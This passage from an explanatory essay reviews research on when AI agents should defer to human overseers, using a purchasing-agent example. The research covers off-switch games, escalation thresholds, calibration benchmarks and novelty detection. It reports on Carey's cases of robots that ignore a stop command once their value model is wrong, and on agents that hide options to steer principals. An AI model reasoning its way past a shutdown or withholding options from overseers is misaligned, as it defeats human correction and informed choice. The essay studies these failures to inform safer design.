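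The buyer may not know at the start that item c exists, so instead of promising a particular result, it can promise to choose the most efficient one given everything that comes up. Pram and Schipper prove that suitable payments make honest reporting the best strategy, provided that each bidder's costs don't depend on what the others know and that everyone values money in the same simple way. The purchasing office could likewise agree with its agent on how to report surprises without agreeing on a response to each one. But this pools only what the participants know, so more rounds won't reveal a danger that neither the agent nor the office has thought of.

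### How law and custom fill the gaps

People manage with incomplete contracts partly because other rules complete them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If somebody later puts a vase of water in its path, the robot will knock the vase over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker with an equally brief contract will walk around the vase, because she understands that the contract includes an unwritten term against breaking things. If she ignored that term, she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed.

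Rewarding the robot for disturbing as little as possible solves this only until the circumstances change. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred, in which case the patients may believe that breaking it will make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building a list of norms into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they want it to be able to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and to count that condemnation as a loss.

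This is different from learning what the user wants. A client might prefer its agent to deceive a supplier, but other people would still condemn it. Stańczak and colleagues use *normative competence* to mean the human ability to judge what is appropriate in a given setting. They describe a model that lacks this ability and recommends an evening at a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol.

Custom would give the purchasing agent part of an answer. An employee who learned that a competitor had bought the supplier would know, without a written rule, not to send the supplier the client's production schedule. Custom is less help in deciding whether to pay more for the part elsewhere or risk stopping the production line, because reasonable businesses would differ. Human workers face such cases too, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that these workers may turn to lawyers or courts. Even an agent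 that understood norms perfectly would therefore sometimes need to ask somebody.

Only testing can show whether AI systems can fill gaps in their instructions as people do. The models that would not pay an extra cent for flour filled these gaps badly, though further training helped.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't settle which methods are acceptable or when the agent should consult the user. Profit is easier to measure than ethical conduct, so a capable agent may pursue profit unethically. With human agents, the law relies on incentives, monitoring and enforcement to prevent this. Kolt argues that these may fail with AI agents, which quickly make large numbers of decisions that people can't interpret. Fear of dismissal can't restrain an AI agent, so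 its designers have to build the restraint in.

### When the agent knows of options the principal doesn't

Leaving the decision with the client is also a weaker safeguard if the agent chooses which options the client hears about. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who decides which actions an agent may take but doesn't know all the actions available. One of their examples is a procurement manager who knows the market better than the company does and has his own aims.

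Suppose the manager always buys the most expensive grade of part that the company allows, and only he can tell whether a job is routine or demanding. The two kinds of job are equally common. The company's utilities, invented for this example, are as follows:

| Grade | Routine job | Demanding job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Mid-range | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Premium | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

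A company that knew of all three grades would forbid the premium one and get 6.5. If it has never heard of the mid-range grade, it will allow premium, since 5.5 is better than 3. The manager therefore gains by not mentioning the mid-range grade. Auster and Pavoni identify general conditions under which an agent hides moderate options so that the principal will accept an extreme one. They also report evidence from a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors, in which advisers offered less knowledgeable customers fewer products, which those customers perceived as more extreme.

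The principal can partly protect itself by listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not. The two kinds of list are equivalent for a principal who knows every option, but a list of prohibitions leaves the agent free to do anything the principal hasn't thought of. The principal can also add a clause that lets the agent propose more options after seeing the task. Under certain conditions, the clause benefits the principal for any given set of options the agent has already disclosed, but it may also lead the agent to disclose less at the start and save its proposals for later.

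An AI purchasing agent earns no commission, but its training may have given it other leanings, such as a preference for finishing tasks. If it asked the office only whether to place or cancel the order, the office might approve the order without realising that one week's supply could be bought instead.

### The off-switch game

An AI agent can have its own reason to leave a decision to a human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The model applies wherever an agent can defer a decision to a human, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017)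 emphasises, so it needs no physical switch.

Suppose the purchasing agent thinks placing the order is worth +10 to the client with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The purchasing office can tell which value is correct.

| Choice | General value | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Act | E[U] | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | E[max(U, 0)] | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

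Deferring is worth 6 because the office approves the order when it is good and cancels it when it is bad. Deferring is at least as good as either alternative whatever the numbers are, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be lower than the average of U or 0. If the agent thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both. As with the shopper who can ask for an opinion about the grapes, the human's decision gives the agent free information about U.

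Deferring is still better when the agent is confident, although the gain is smaller. If the order is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01, the expected value is 9.7 for acting and 9.9 for deferring.

Deferring to the human works only if the human's decision depends on U. If the office approved orders by tossing a coin, deferring in the first example would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the agent should stop. Similarly, a robot has no reason to preserve a switch that somebody presses at random.

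### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose the office makes the wrong decision with probability e. It approves a good order with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

This is better than stopping as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%, so an agent as unsure as this one should defer even to a fairly unreliable office. The confident agent gets 9.7 from acting and 9.9 − 10.1e from deferring, so it should defer only if e is below about 2%. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

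Wängberg and colleagues derive the general formula, which works for any beliefs about U and allows the human to make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. If the office rejects good orders with probability r and approves bad ones with probability a, deferring in the first example is worth

6(1 − r) − 8a

Asking an office that approves everything (r = 0, a = 1) has a value of −2, the same as acting without asking. Asking an office that rejects everything has a value of 0, the same as stopping. If an office never rejects a good order, asking it is better than stopping as long as it approves fewer than three-quarters of the bad ones.

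Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had assumed instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the probability that the human lets the robot act is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the office would approve the +10 order 73% of the time and the −20 order 12% of the time, and deferring would be worth about 3.4. As β grows, both figures approach 50% and the value falls towards the −1 of the coin toss.

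When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices is

σ² × (average slope of the approval probability) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely approval becomes as U rises. A correction is a human decision that reverses what the robot would have done alone. The first term is therefore the value of the human's judgement, which matters more when the robot is uncertain. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if those corrections were random.

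Designers have reason not to make agents as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, the robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer and less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Humans who can't decide

Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible human as someone who sometimes tries to get the worst result. This gives the right probabilities, but Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find the assumption counterintuitive and object that the robot never learns what the human likes. In their version, the human first tells the robot some of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons, then decides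 whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her.

The earlier conclusions mostly hold. Deferring to the human is always optimal if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal if the human makes mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty. When the human is fallible and the robot is unsure, whether deferring is optimal depends on the numbers, as it did with 6 − 14e.

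Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who can't tell two options apart when their values are close. Suppose the purchasing office can see that a −20 order is worse than no order, but can't decide whether a +10 order is better than none. In the bad case it cancels the order, which is worth 0. In the good case it answers that either choice would do, so the result could be 10 or 0. Indecision also carries a penalty, set at 1 here. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 at best and 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 at worst. Since stopping is worth 0, an agent that goes by the worst figure should stop, while one that goes by the best figure should ask.

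A similar problem arises when the human has conflicting aims, such as keeping plans secret and keeping the production line running. If the human is rational, no other option serves every aim better than deferring does. This result is weaker than the earlier one, because deferring may not serve every aim better than the other options either, and the theory then gives no basis for choosing between them.

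In 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues gave each robot 30 slightly unreliable comparisons and varied how it used them to estimate the human's tastes. Robots that used a single best estimate never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Calculating that uncertainty more precisely made little difference. The paper treats every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is too strong for most agents. For example, a purchasing agent that places an order without asking does not prevent the office from cancelling it.

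### What the human has to know

In the basic game, the human knows U, which is plausible if the only doubt is about her own wishes. The office knows how much the client values secrecy, for example, but it may know no more than the agent, or even less, about what a hostile owner would do. If the agent asks for approval without mentioning the takeover, the office will judge the order as an ordinary one and approve it, and deferring will again be worth −2. The office can use what it knows about the client only if the agent shares what it knows about the supplier.

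Another assumption in the game is that the agent can learn about U only from the human. An agent that could check the confidentiality clause in the supplier's contract might settle its doubts without asking anyone. The game also leaves out any downside to asking. If asking reduced the value of deferring by 5, the unsure agent should still ask, but the confident one, which gains only 0.2 by deferring, should not.

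### When the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses

The remaining premise is that the agent's beliefs about U include the truth. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues left the effects of a mistaken model to future work. Ryan Carey examined them in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. Carey argued that a robot of this kind obeys a shutdown command only because the command gives it information about what the human values. He constructed formal examples in which the robot loses this reason to obey because a programmer made an error in its set of possible reward functions.

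Suppose the purchasing agent has learned from ordinary orders that buying the part is worth either +10 or +4, each with probability 1/2. Because of the takeover, the true value is −20, which the agent doesn't consider possible. It calculates that buying without asking is worth 7 on average. Deferring to a perfect office is also worth 7, since the office would approve in both cases. Deferring to an office that makes mistakes with probability e is worth 7(1 − e), so any chance of a mistake makes acting look better to the agent.

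If the office then told the agent to stop, the agent would conclude that the office was wrong, because placing the order is right under every hypothesis it has. The agent is uncertain about what the client wants, as the theory recommends, but its list of hypotheses omits the correct one. In a small world this would be a programming error that somebody could find and correct, but in a large world nobody has a complete list to check the agent's against.

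One reply is to add "something else" to the list. Suppose the agent gives it a probability of 0.02, the figure from De Morgan's rule, and assumes that the order would then be worth −20. Acting is now worth 6.46 and deferring 6.86 − 7.26e, so asking is better if the office makes mistakes less than about 5.5% of the time. If the probability is 0.10 instead, the limit rises to about 24%. The extra state is more useful here than it was for choosing between suppliers, because the agent doesn't have to describe what might go wrong, as long as the office would recognise it. But somebody still has to make up the probability and the utility.

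Carey preferred systems that would obey a command to stop even if their model of human values was partly wrong. Their obedience might depend, for instance, only on one small, verified component working. The client could set its payment system to block any order that the office has cancelled, whatever the agent calculates. This would make the office's veto effective, but it can only veto an order it has doubts about. If the agent sees nothing unusual in the takeover and doesn't mention it, the order will probably go through.

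## How sure an agent must be before it acts without asking

An agent needs an *escalation threshold*, a probability of being right below which it should ask a human instead of acting. In the off-switch game, asking has no downside, so an agent with any doubt should put its plan to a human who knows the answer. But the staff of a real purchasing office have other work, and an agent that asked them about every order would save them little time.

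### Deriving the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. Suppose the agent has settled on a decision and has a probability p of being right. If it acts and is right, there is no loss. If it acts and is wrong, the client loses c_w. If it asks, it takes up overseer time worth c_l, and the overseer then makes the right decision. Acting therefore costs (1 − p)c_w on average, while asking always costs c_l. The agent should ask if

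(1 − p)c_w > c_l, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If a wrong order costs the client $200 and a question takes up $50 of the office's time (invented amounts), the agent should act without asking when it is more than 75% sure (1 − 50/200). At 80% it should act, because acting costs $40 on average, less than the $50 for a question. At 70% acting would cost $60 on average, so it should ask. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% if an error costs twice as much as a question, 90% if it costs ten times as much, and 99% if it costs a hundred times as much.

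In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow analysed the *reject option*, which lets a pattern-recognition system decline to classify an input when an error would be too likely. Researchers working on *learning to defer* later trained systems that pass such inputs to an expert and learn when to do so while learning to classify.

How well the threshold works depends on the agent's *calibration*, the match between how sure it says it is and how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the average cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Suppose the true probability that the agent is right is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50% and 100%. Always asking and never asking both cost $50 per order, while a perfectly calibrated agent with a threshold of 75% costs $37.50. An agent that overestimates its chances by 10 points costs $39.50,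 and one that overestimates them by 20 points costs $45.50. At 25 points the agent never asks, so the threshold saves the client nothing. The added cost in this example grows with the square of the error, so small errors in calibration add little.

### When the overseer may be wrong too

If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability h, asking costs c_l + h × c_w, and the agent should ask only if

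p < 1 − h − c_l/c_w

With h at 0.1, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. An agent that is 70% sure should now act, since acting costs 0.3 × $200 = $60 on average and asking costs $50 + 0.1 × $200 = $70. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches the same threshold for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one.

Shaikh's model also covers an agent that can ask partway through a task. If finishing alone would cost another $20 of computing, the threshold for continuing without asking rises by 20/200, from 65% back to 75%. But the next step may show whether the plan is working, and the agent can still ask afterwards, so the best threshold may be lower than this figure and is never higher. Shaikh tested a simpler version, with a constant threshold, on a pair of small coding models. At equal cost, it did better than waiting for a finished answer before deciding whether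 to hand over.

In the formula, the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, but people and agents may find the same cases hard. Suppose the office gets 10% of ordinary questions wrong but 40% of questions about takeovers. The threshold for a takeover is then only 35%, so an agent that is 50% sure should act rather than ask. But acting would cost $100 on average and asking $130, so holding the order may be better than either.

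### The thresholds models use by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how sure language models must be before they act without asking, when nobody gives them a threshold. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The tasks came from records of human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films somebody would rate more highly.

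In each trial, the model read a case and the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700), then made a prediction. It then chose either to implement its prediction or to escalate to a human. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line relating its escalation rate to the stated accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line crosses 50%. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the cost ratio for which each threshold would be right.

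| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error ÷ cost of a question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The models had no information about costs at this stage, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. Neither model size nor family predicts the threshold. The larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini has a far lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Switching models could therefore make a company's agent ask much more or much less often, even with the same instructions. The figures are rough because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. A threshold over 100% means only that the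 fitted escalation rate was still above 50% at perfect accuracy.

The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the accuracy figure and finding which stated accuracy had produced the same rate of escalation. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80% against an actual 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. The method is indirect, since a model might escalate more without the figure simply because it has less information.

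Overconfidence and caution were separate traits. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of the eight models, but was still among the most inclined to escalate.

### Telling a model what mistakes cost

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also let the models reason at greater length. The table shows how often each model made the choice this threshold requires.

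| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Longer reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both longer reasoning and cost information to decide better when to act. Longer reasoning alone improved its predictions, but it also escalated less and so acted in too many cases. GPT-5-mini gained from either one alone, although the paper's introduction claims that cost information alone has no effect.

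The researchers got even better results by further training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. These show how to get the error rate from the stated accuracy, multiply it by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. With an accuracy of 80% and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act. The trained model nearly always made the right choice at ratios from 2 to 50, and it scored 100% on the films, which its training had not covered.

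When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the score fell to about 84%. The model had learned to apply the threshold but not to estimate p, so it still did the arithmetic correctly but used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. This does little harm at extreme cost ratios, because the right choice is the same for a wide range of accuracies. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold lies close to the made-up figures, the model was right in only 48–68% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

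### Asking only when the answer would help

Even a very unsure agent has no reason to ask an overseer who knows no more than it does. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, therefore base the decision to ask on the *value of support*, the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output. They prove that the policy that asks least often, while limiting the share of useful help the agent misses, is to ask whenever the value of support exceeds a threshold.

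For instance, the purchasing agent might be 70% sure that it has the right part number and 70% sure that the new owner will deliver on time. The office has the engineering drawings and would catch 95% of wrong part numbers, so asking about the part number has a 0.3 × 0.95 = 28.5% chance of preventing a mistake. The office knows little about the new owner and would catch only 10% of wrong forecasts, so asking about the delivery has a 3% chance. If a question costs $50 and a mistake costs $200, the question is worth asking when it has more than a 25% chance of preventing the mistake. So the agent should ask about the part number but not about the delivery, although it is equally unsure of both.

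If the overseer is fallible, asking corrects a wrong decision with probability (1 − p)(1 − h) and spoils a right one with probability ph. The agent should ask when the difference, 1 − p − h, is greater than c_l/c_w.

*DelegationBench* treats the need for permission as a separate reason to ask, even for an agent that has every fact. The client may want to decide for itself whether to keep buying from a competitor, even if its decision would be no better than the agent's.

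An agent can learn whether help would have mattered only by asking for it. In Kiyani and colleagues' method, each case gets a score that estimates the value of help, and the agent asks for help when the score is above a cut-off. The agent also asks in a small random share of the cases below the cut-off. If help proves useful in one of these random cases, the cut-off falls sharply, because that case represents many others that the agent didn't check. If help proves useful in a case above the cut-off, the cut-off rises slightly.

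The tests covered medical diagnosis, questions about tables, plans for a household robot and mathematics problems, with three models on each. As a baseline, each model decided for itself when to ask for help, and the method aimed to miss no more useful help than this baseline did. With scores learned from the text of each case, the method asked less often than the baseline in all 12 combinations of task and model. With the model's own confidence as the score, the results were erratic, and the method asked considerably more often than the baseline in some combinations.

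The method also has a weak mathematical guarantee that holds for any sequence of cases. If the agent asks at random in 5% of cases, then at 95% confidence the guarantee is essentially empty after 1,000 cases in which help would have mattered. After 100,000 such cases, it still allows the share in which the agent fails to ask to exceed the target by about 9 percentage points. In the experiments, the share did settle at its target. But one missed question about a takeover hardly changes a long-run share, however serious the mistake.

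Other researchers train the model to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the model gained 0.3 for a question about missing information and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and training on software improved its questions about database queries, which suggests a general skill. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. Without the reward for when to ask, the model asked less often, and its questions failed about twice as often, mainly because it answered them itself or restated the request. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. These researchers could reward good questions because they knew which requests were incomplete,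 but nobody knows this about an unforeseen case.

### Whether agents ask in practice

Without such help, even the newest models seldom ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model exceeded 5%. Of the models' 609 questions, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. The agents in *iPrefBench* (2026) phrased their questions well but failed to notice when they needed to ask. The two findings are compatible, because a well-phrased question can still be about something the user has already stated.

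An agent that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that asks. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 78 successful runs on shopping-style tasks in which the agent had to identify the item an unclear request referred to. In 69 of them, the request still had at least two possible readings when the agent chose. Only three runs included an answer that settled which item was meant before the agent chose.

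An agent's own questions are least likely to prevent a mistake when the missing information is a restriction. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of model and supporting software on 48 tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints were made unclear. Unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The study estimated that if every question the agents asked had brought full information, the answers could have rescued unfinished work but would have left most of the violations in place. A likely reason is that an agent without a clear goal gets stuck, whereas one that doesn't know about a restriction can finish the job. The takeover is the second kind of gap, because the agent can still place the order by following the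 approved-supplier rule.

The formula also implies that an agent should be more cautious when errors do more harm. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. The model should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask about the other. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should not. When they should have held back, their written replies refused or asked about equally often whether the task would change something, such as a bank balance (63.0%), or only produce a report (62.0%). A wrong report can also do a lot of harm, so this comparison only indirectly tests whether models are more cautious when errors are more harmful.

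*DelegationBench* tests this more directly, with pairs of scenarios that differ in what is at stake. Raising the stakes reduced the rate at which models acted by 0 to 65 points, but some pairs also differed in other ways. In the pairs where only the stakes changed, the rate fell by 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, so current models vary widely in how much they adjust to the stakes.

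Results from the same benchmark are a reason to distrust thresholds measured by asking a model what it would do. All ten models stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Rewording the question without changing its meaning shifted how often one model chose to act by as much as 52.5 percentage points. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked models directly whether to implement or escalate, so the models may well escalate less in real use than their thresholds suggest.

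### When there is no accuracy figure

The cases in that experiment were all of familiar kinds, and each accuracy figure was based on thousands of earlier bookings, loans, comments or ratings. The agent has no such record for the takeover. Suppose that 90% of the client's past orders from this supplier were right, but only 60% of its orders from suppliers that had recently changed hands. The agent can't tell which record is the better guide to a takeover by the client's main competitor, so it knows only that p lies between 0.6 and 0.9. With the costs used so far, the threshold of 75% falls inside that range, so the agent can't decide by the rule alone and needs a further principle.

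| How the agent treats the range | Acting | Asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (p = 0.6) | costs $80 | costs $50 | Ask |
| Best case (p = 0.9) | costs $20 | costs $50 | Act |
| Average (p = 0.75) | costs $50 | costs $50 | Either |
| Smallest possible regret | regret up to $30 | regret up to $30 | Either |

A Bayesian would average over the range, which here gives an exact tie between acting and asking. Savage's minimax regret also gives a tie, since either choice could turn out $30 worse than the other. Binmore's weighted average of the two ends of the range gives a tie if the weights are equal, and favors asking if the low end gets any more weight than the high end.

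An agent that judges by the worst case should ask whenever the lowest credible value of p is below the threshold. One objection is that the threshold already accounts for how serious errors are, so using the lowest p as well counts the same danger twice. But if models are overconfident in two-thirds of conditions, leaning towards a low value of p corrects a known bias rather than counting the danger twice.

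Deciding where the range should stop is harder. An agent that couldn't rule out any value of p would have to consider p = 0, where acting costs $200, and so would always ask. Almost any order could go wrong in a way that nobody has listed, so this agent would be no use to a busy office. The agent must also consider the worst case for the office's own error rate. If the office might be wrong up to 30% of the time, asking could cost $50 + 0.3 × $200 = $110, which is more than the $80 for acting, so by the same principle the agent would act. It would ask only if the office's error rate was sure to be below 15%.

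Often the agent doesn't need these principles. With a reliable overseer and p anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, it should ask if an error costs more than ten times as much as a question and act if an error costs less than two and a half times as much, so the principles matter only between those ratios. An order that gave away the client's production plans could easily cost more than $500, so the purchasing agent should send its $50 question. If the office errs 5% of the time, the loss has to exceed $1,000 for asking to be better at every p in that range. An office that errs 10% of the time can't improve on an agent that is right 90% of the time, however large the loss, though it can still help an agent that is right closer to 60% of the time.

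The answer to a question may also cover later orders. If the client would otherwise repeat a $200 mistake every month for a year before anyone noticed, one question could save $2,400. The confidence an agent needs before acting without asking a reliable overseer then rises to about 98%. A routine question doesn't bring this saving when the client has already settled the policy.

This all assumes that the agent treats its p as uncertain. If its record with the supplier was 98% and it still treated that figure as certain after the takeover, it would place the order even if an error were forty times as bad as asking a question. Qwen3.5-9B made a similar mistake with the accuracy figures it invented.

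## Recognising a novel situation before an irreversible mistake

The purchasing agent has to notice that the takeover matters before it can doubt that its 98% record still applies. Otherwise it will place the order without asking, and may reveal the client's production plans to a competitor, which nobody can undo.

### Three kinds of novelty

A situation can be new to an agent in at least three ways. The input may be unlike anything the agent has seen, as when a supplier quotes fifty times the usual price. It may look familiar but mean something different, as when the approved supplier offers the usual part at the usual price but now has a hostile owner. Or two rules may conflict for the first time. For example, an agent told to buy from the approved supplier and to keep the client's production plans from competitors could do both for years, but may be unable to since the takeover.

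*Outlier detection* looks for observations that past experience makes improbable. In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, an undated set of slides, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich measures how surprising an observation is:

anomaly score = −log P(observation, given what the agent saw and did before)

Suppose the agent expects the quoted price to stay the same with probability 0.9, to change by up to 5% with probability 0.099, and to change by more than that with probability 0.001. The scores are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, or about 0.1, 2.3 and 6.9. An alarm set at 5 would stop the agent if the price were fifty times too high. But if the new owner leaves the price alone, the score is 0.1, the same as on any other day when the price doesn't change, and the alarm would not stop the agent.

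| Kind of novelty | Purchasing example | Can outlier detection catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | A price fifty times the usual one | Usually |
| Familiar input with a new meaning | The usual offer from a supplier with a hostile owner | Only if the data include ownership |
| Conflict between rules | "Buy from the approved supplier" against "keep our plans from competitors" | Not if each order looks normal |

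A detector that considers several measurements together can catch some odd combinations. In Dietterich's example, a weather station's temperature and humidity readings may be improbable as a pair. If the temperature looks normal by itself, the humidity sensor is probably broken. A detector could flag "approved supplier owned by a competitor" in the same way, once someone had added ownership to the data.

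Sometimes an agent has the information it needs to recognise a novel situation but doesn't use it. *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025) contrasts a lane-following system whose camera shows snow on the road, but which wasn't trained on snow, with a vehicle near a volcano whose sensors can't tell lava from rock. The purchasing agent resembles the first vehicle if it reads the business news but judges orders only by price, quantity and delivery date. If it doesn't read the news, it resembles the second, and no detector will help because the agent lacks the information.

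Even a good detector shows only that something is unusual. A bank may flag a card payment because it is far larger than the customer's normal spending, even though the customer has just bought a house and needs furniture. An agent that escalated every unusual order would send the office many harmless cases. Dietterich gave autonomous systems a B for detecting anomalies, a D for explaining them and an F for improvising a response. These grades are one expert's opinion and are several years old.

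### Asking after the mistake

CoinRun is a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents skilfully avoided the obstacles, missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin. The agents had seen coins before, but the coin's position now mattered in a way it hadn't during training.

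Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help would solve this. Their agent could get its next move from a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. They tried five rules for asking when the agent was unsure of its next move, and ran each on 1,000 levels. All five did better than never asking. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself.

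The researchers then used an outlier detector, first on the screen images and then on the agent's internal representation of them. The second version did better than the five rules, but only about as well as asking at random moments. Random questions probably helped because some came early, while the agent could still reach the coin.

To test whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on levels with moved coins, which a designer couldn't do for an unforeseen change. Under the rule that used screen images, the agent asked for help in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was visible and in none when it wasn't. Under the rule that used the agent's internal representation, it asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). Training had led this second rule to trigger requests near ledges, where many of the coins lay. This suggests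 that the agent's representation didn't include the coin, because the agent had never needed to represent it to earn its reward.

A purchasing system trained only on orders where ownership made no difference might likewise fail to represent ownership. Language models have an advantage over the CoinRun agent because their training text covers takeovers, but they still have to apply that knowledge to the order at hand. More varied training also helps. The CoinRun agents missed the coin less often when more of their training levels placed it randomly, but someone first had to think of moving it. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for agents that never interact with the expert during training and must decide when to ask under new conditions.

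Some evidence suggests that language models can recognise danger when they are allowed to quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave agents the option of quitting risky or ambiguous tasks. On one benchmark, ToolEmu, this made them significantly safer and hardly less helpful. But a task can be risky without being new, so this result does not show that agents can recognise novel situations. They also have no reason to quit when an order looks routine.

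### Why ordinary learning guarantees don't help

Learning theorists have proved that many algorithms improve with experience. Their results usually concern *regret*, the gap between what the agent achieves and what a reference policy (a rule that assigns an action to every input) would have achieved. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per case shrinks towards zero. An agent that made 100 mistakes in 10,000 orders and 1,000 in a million would meet this guarantee, because its error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%. But it would have made ten times as many mistakes, and any one of them might ruin the client.

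Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that formal guarantees for learning algorithms usually assume the agent can recover from its mistakes. Most of these algorithms essentially try every possible behaviour and keep what works. Some theorists assume that actions have no lasting effect, or that somebody resets the agent after each attempt. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation.

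The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show the flaw in that last comparison. One untried action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. An agent that picks Hell gets a perfect score by that measure from then on, because nothing it does there could increase its reward. Without help, the agent cannot tell beforehand which action is which.

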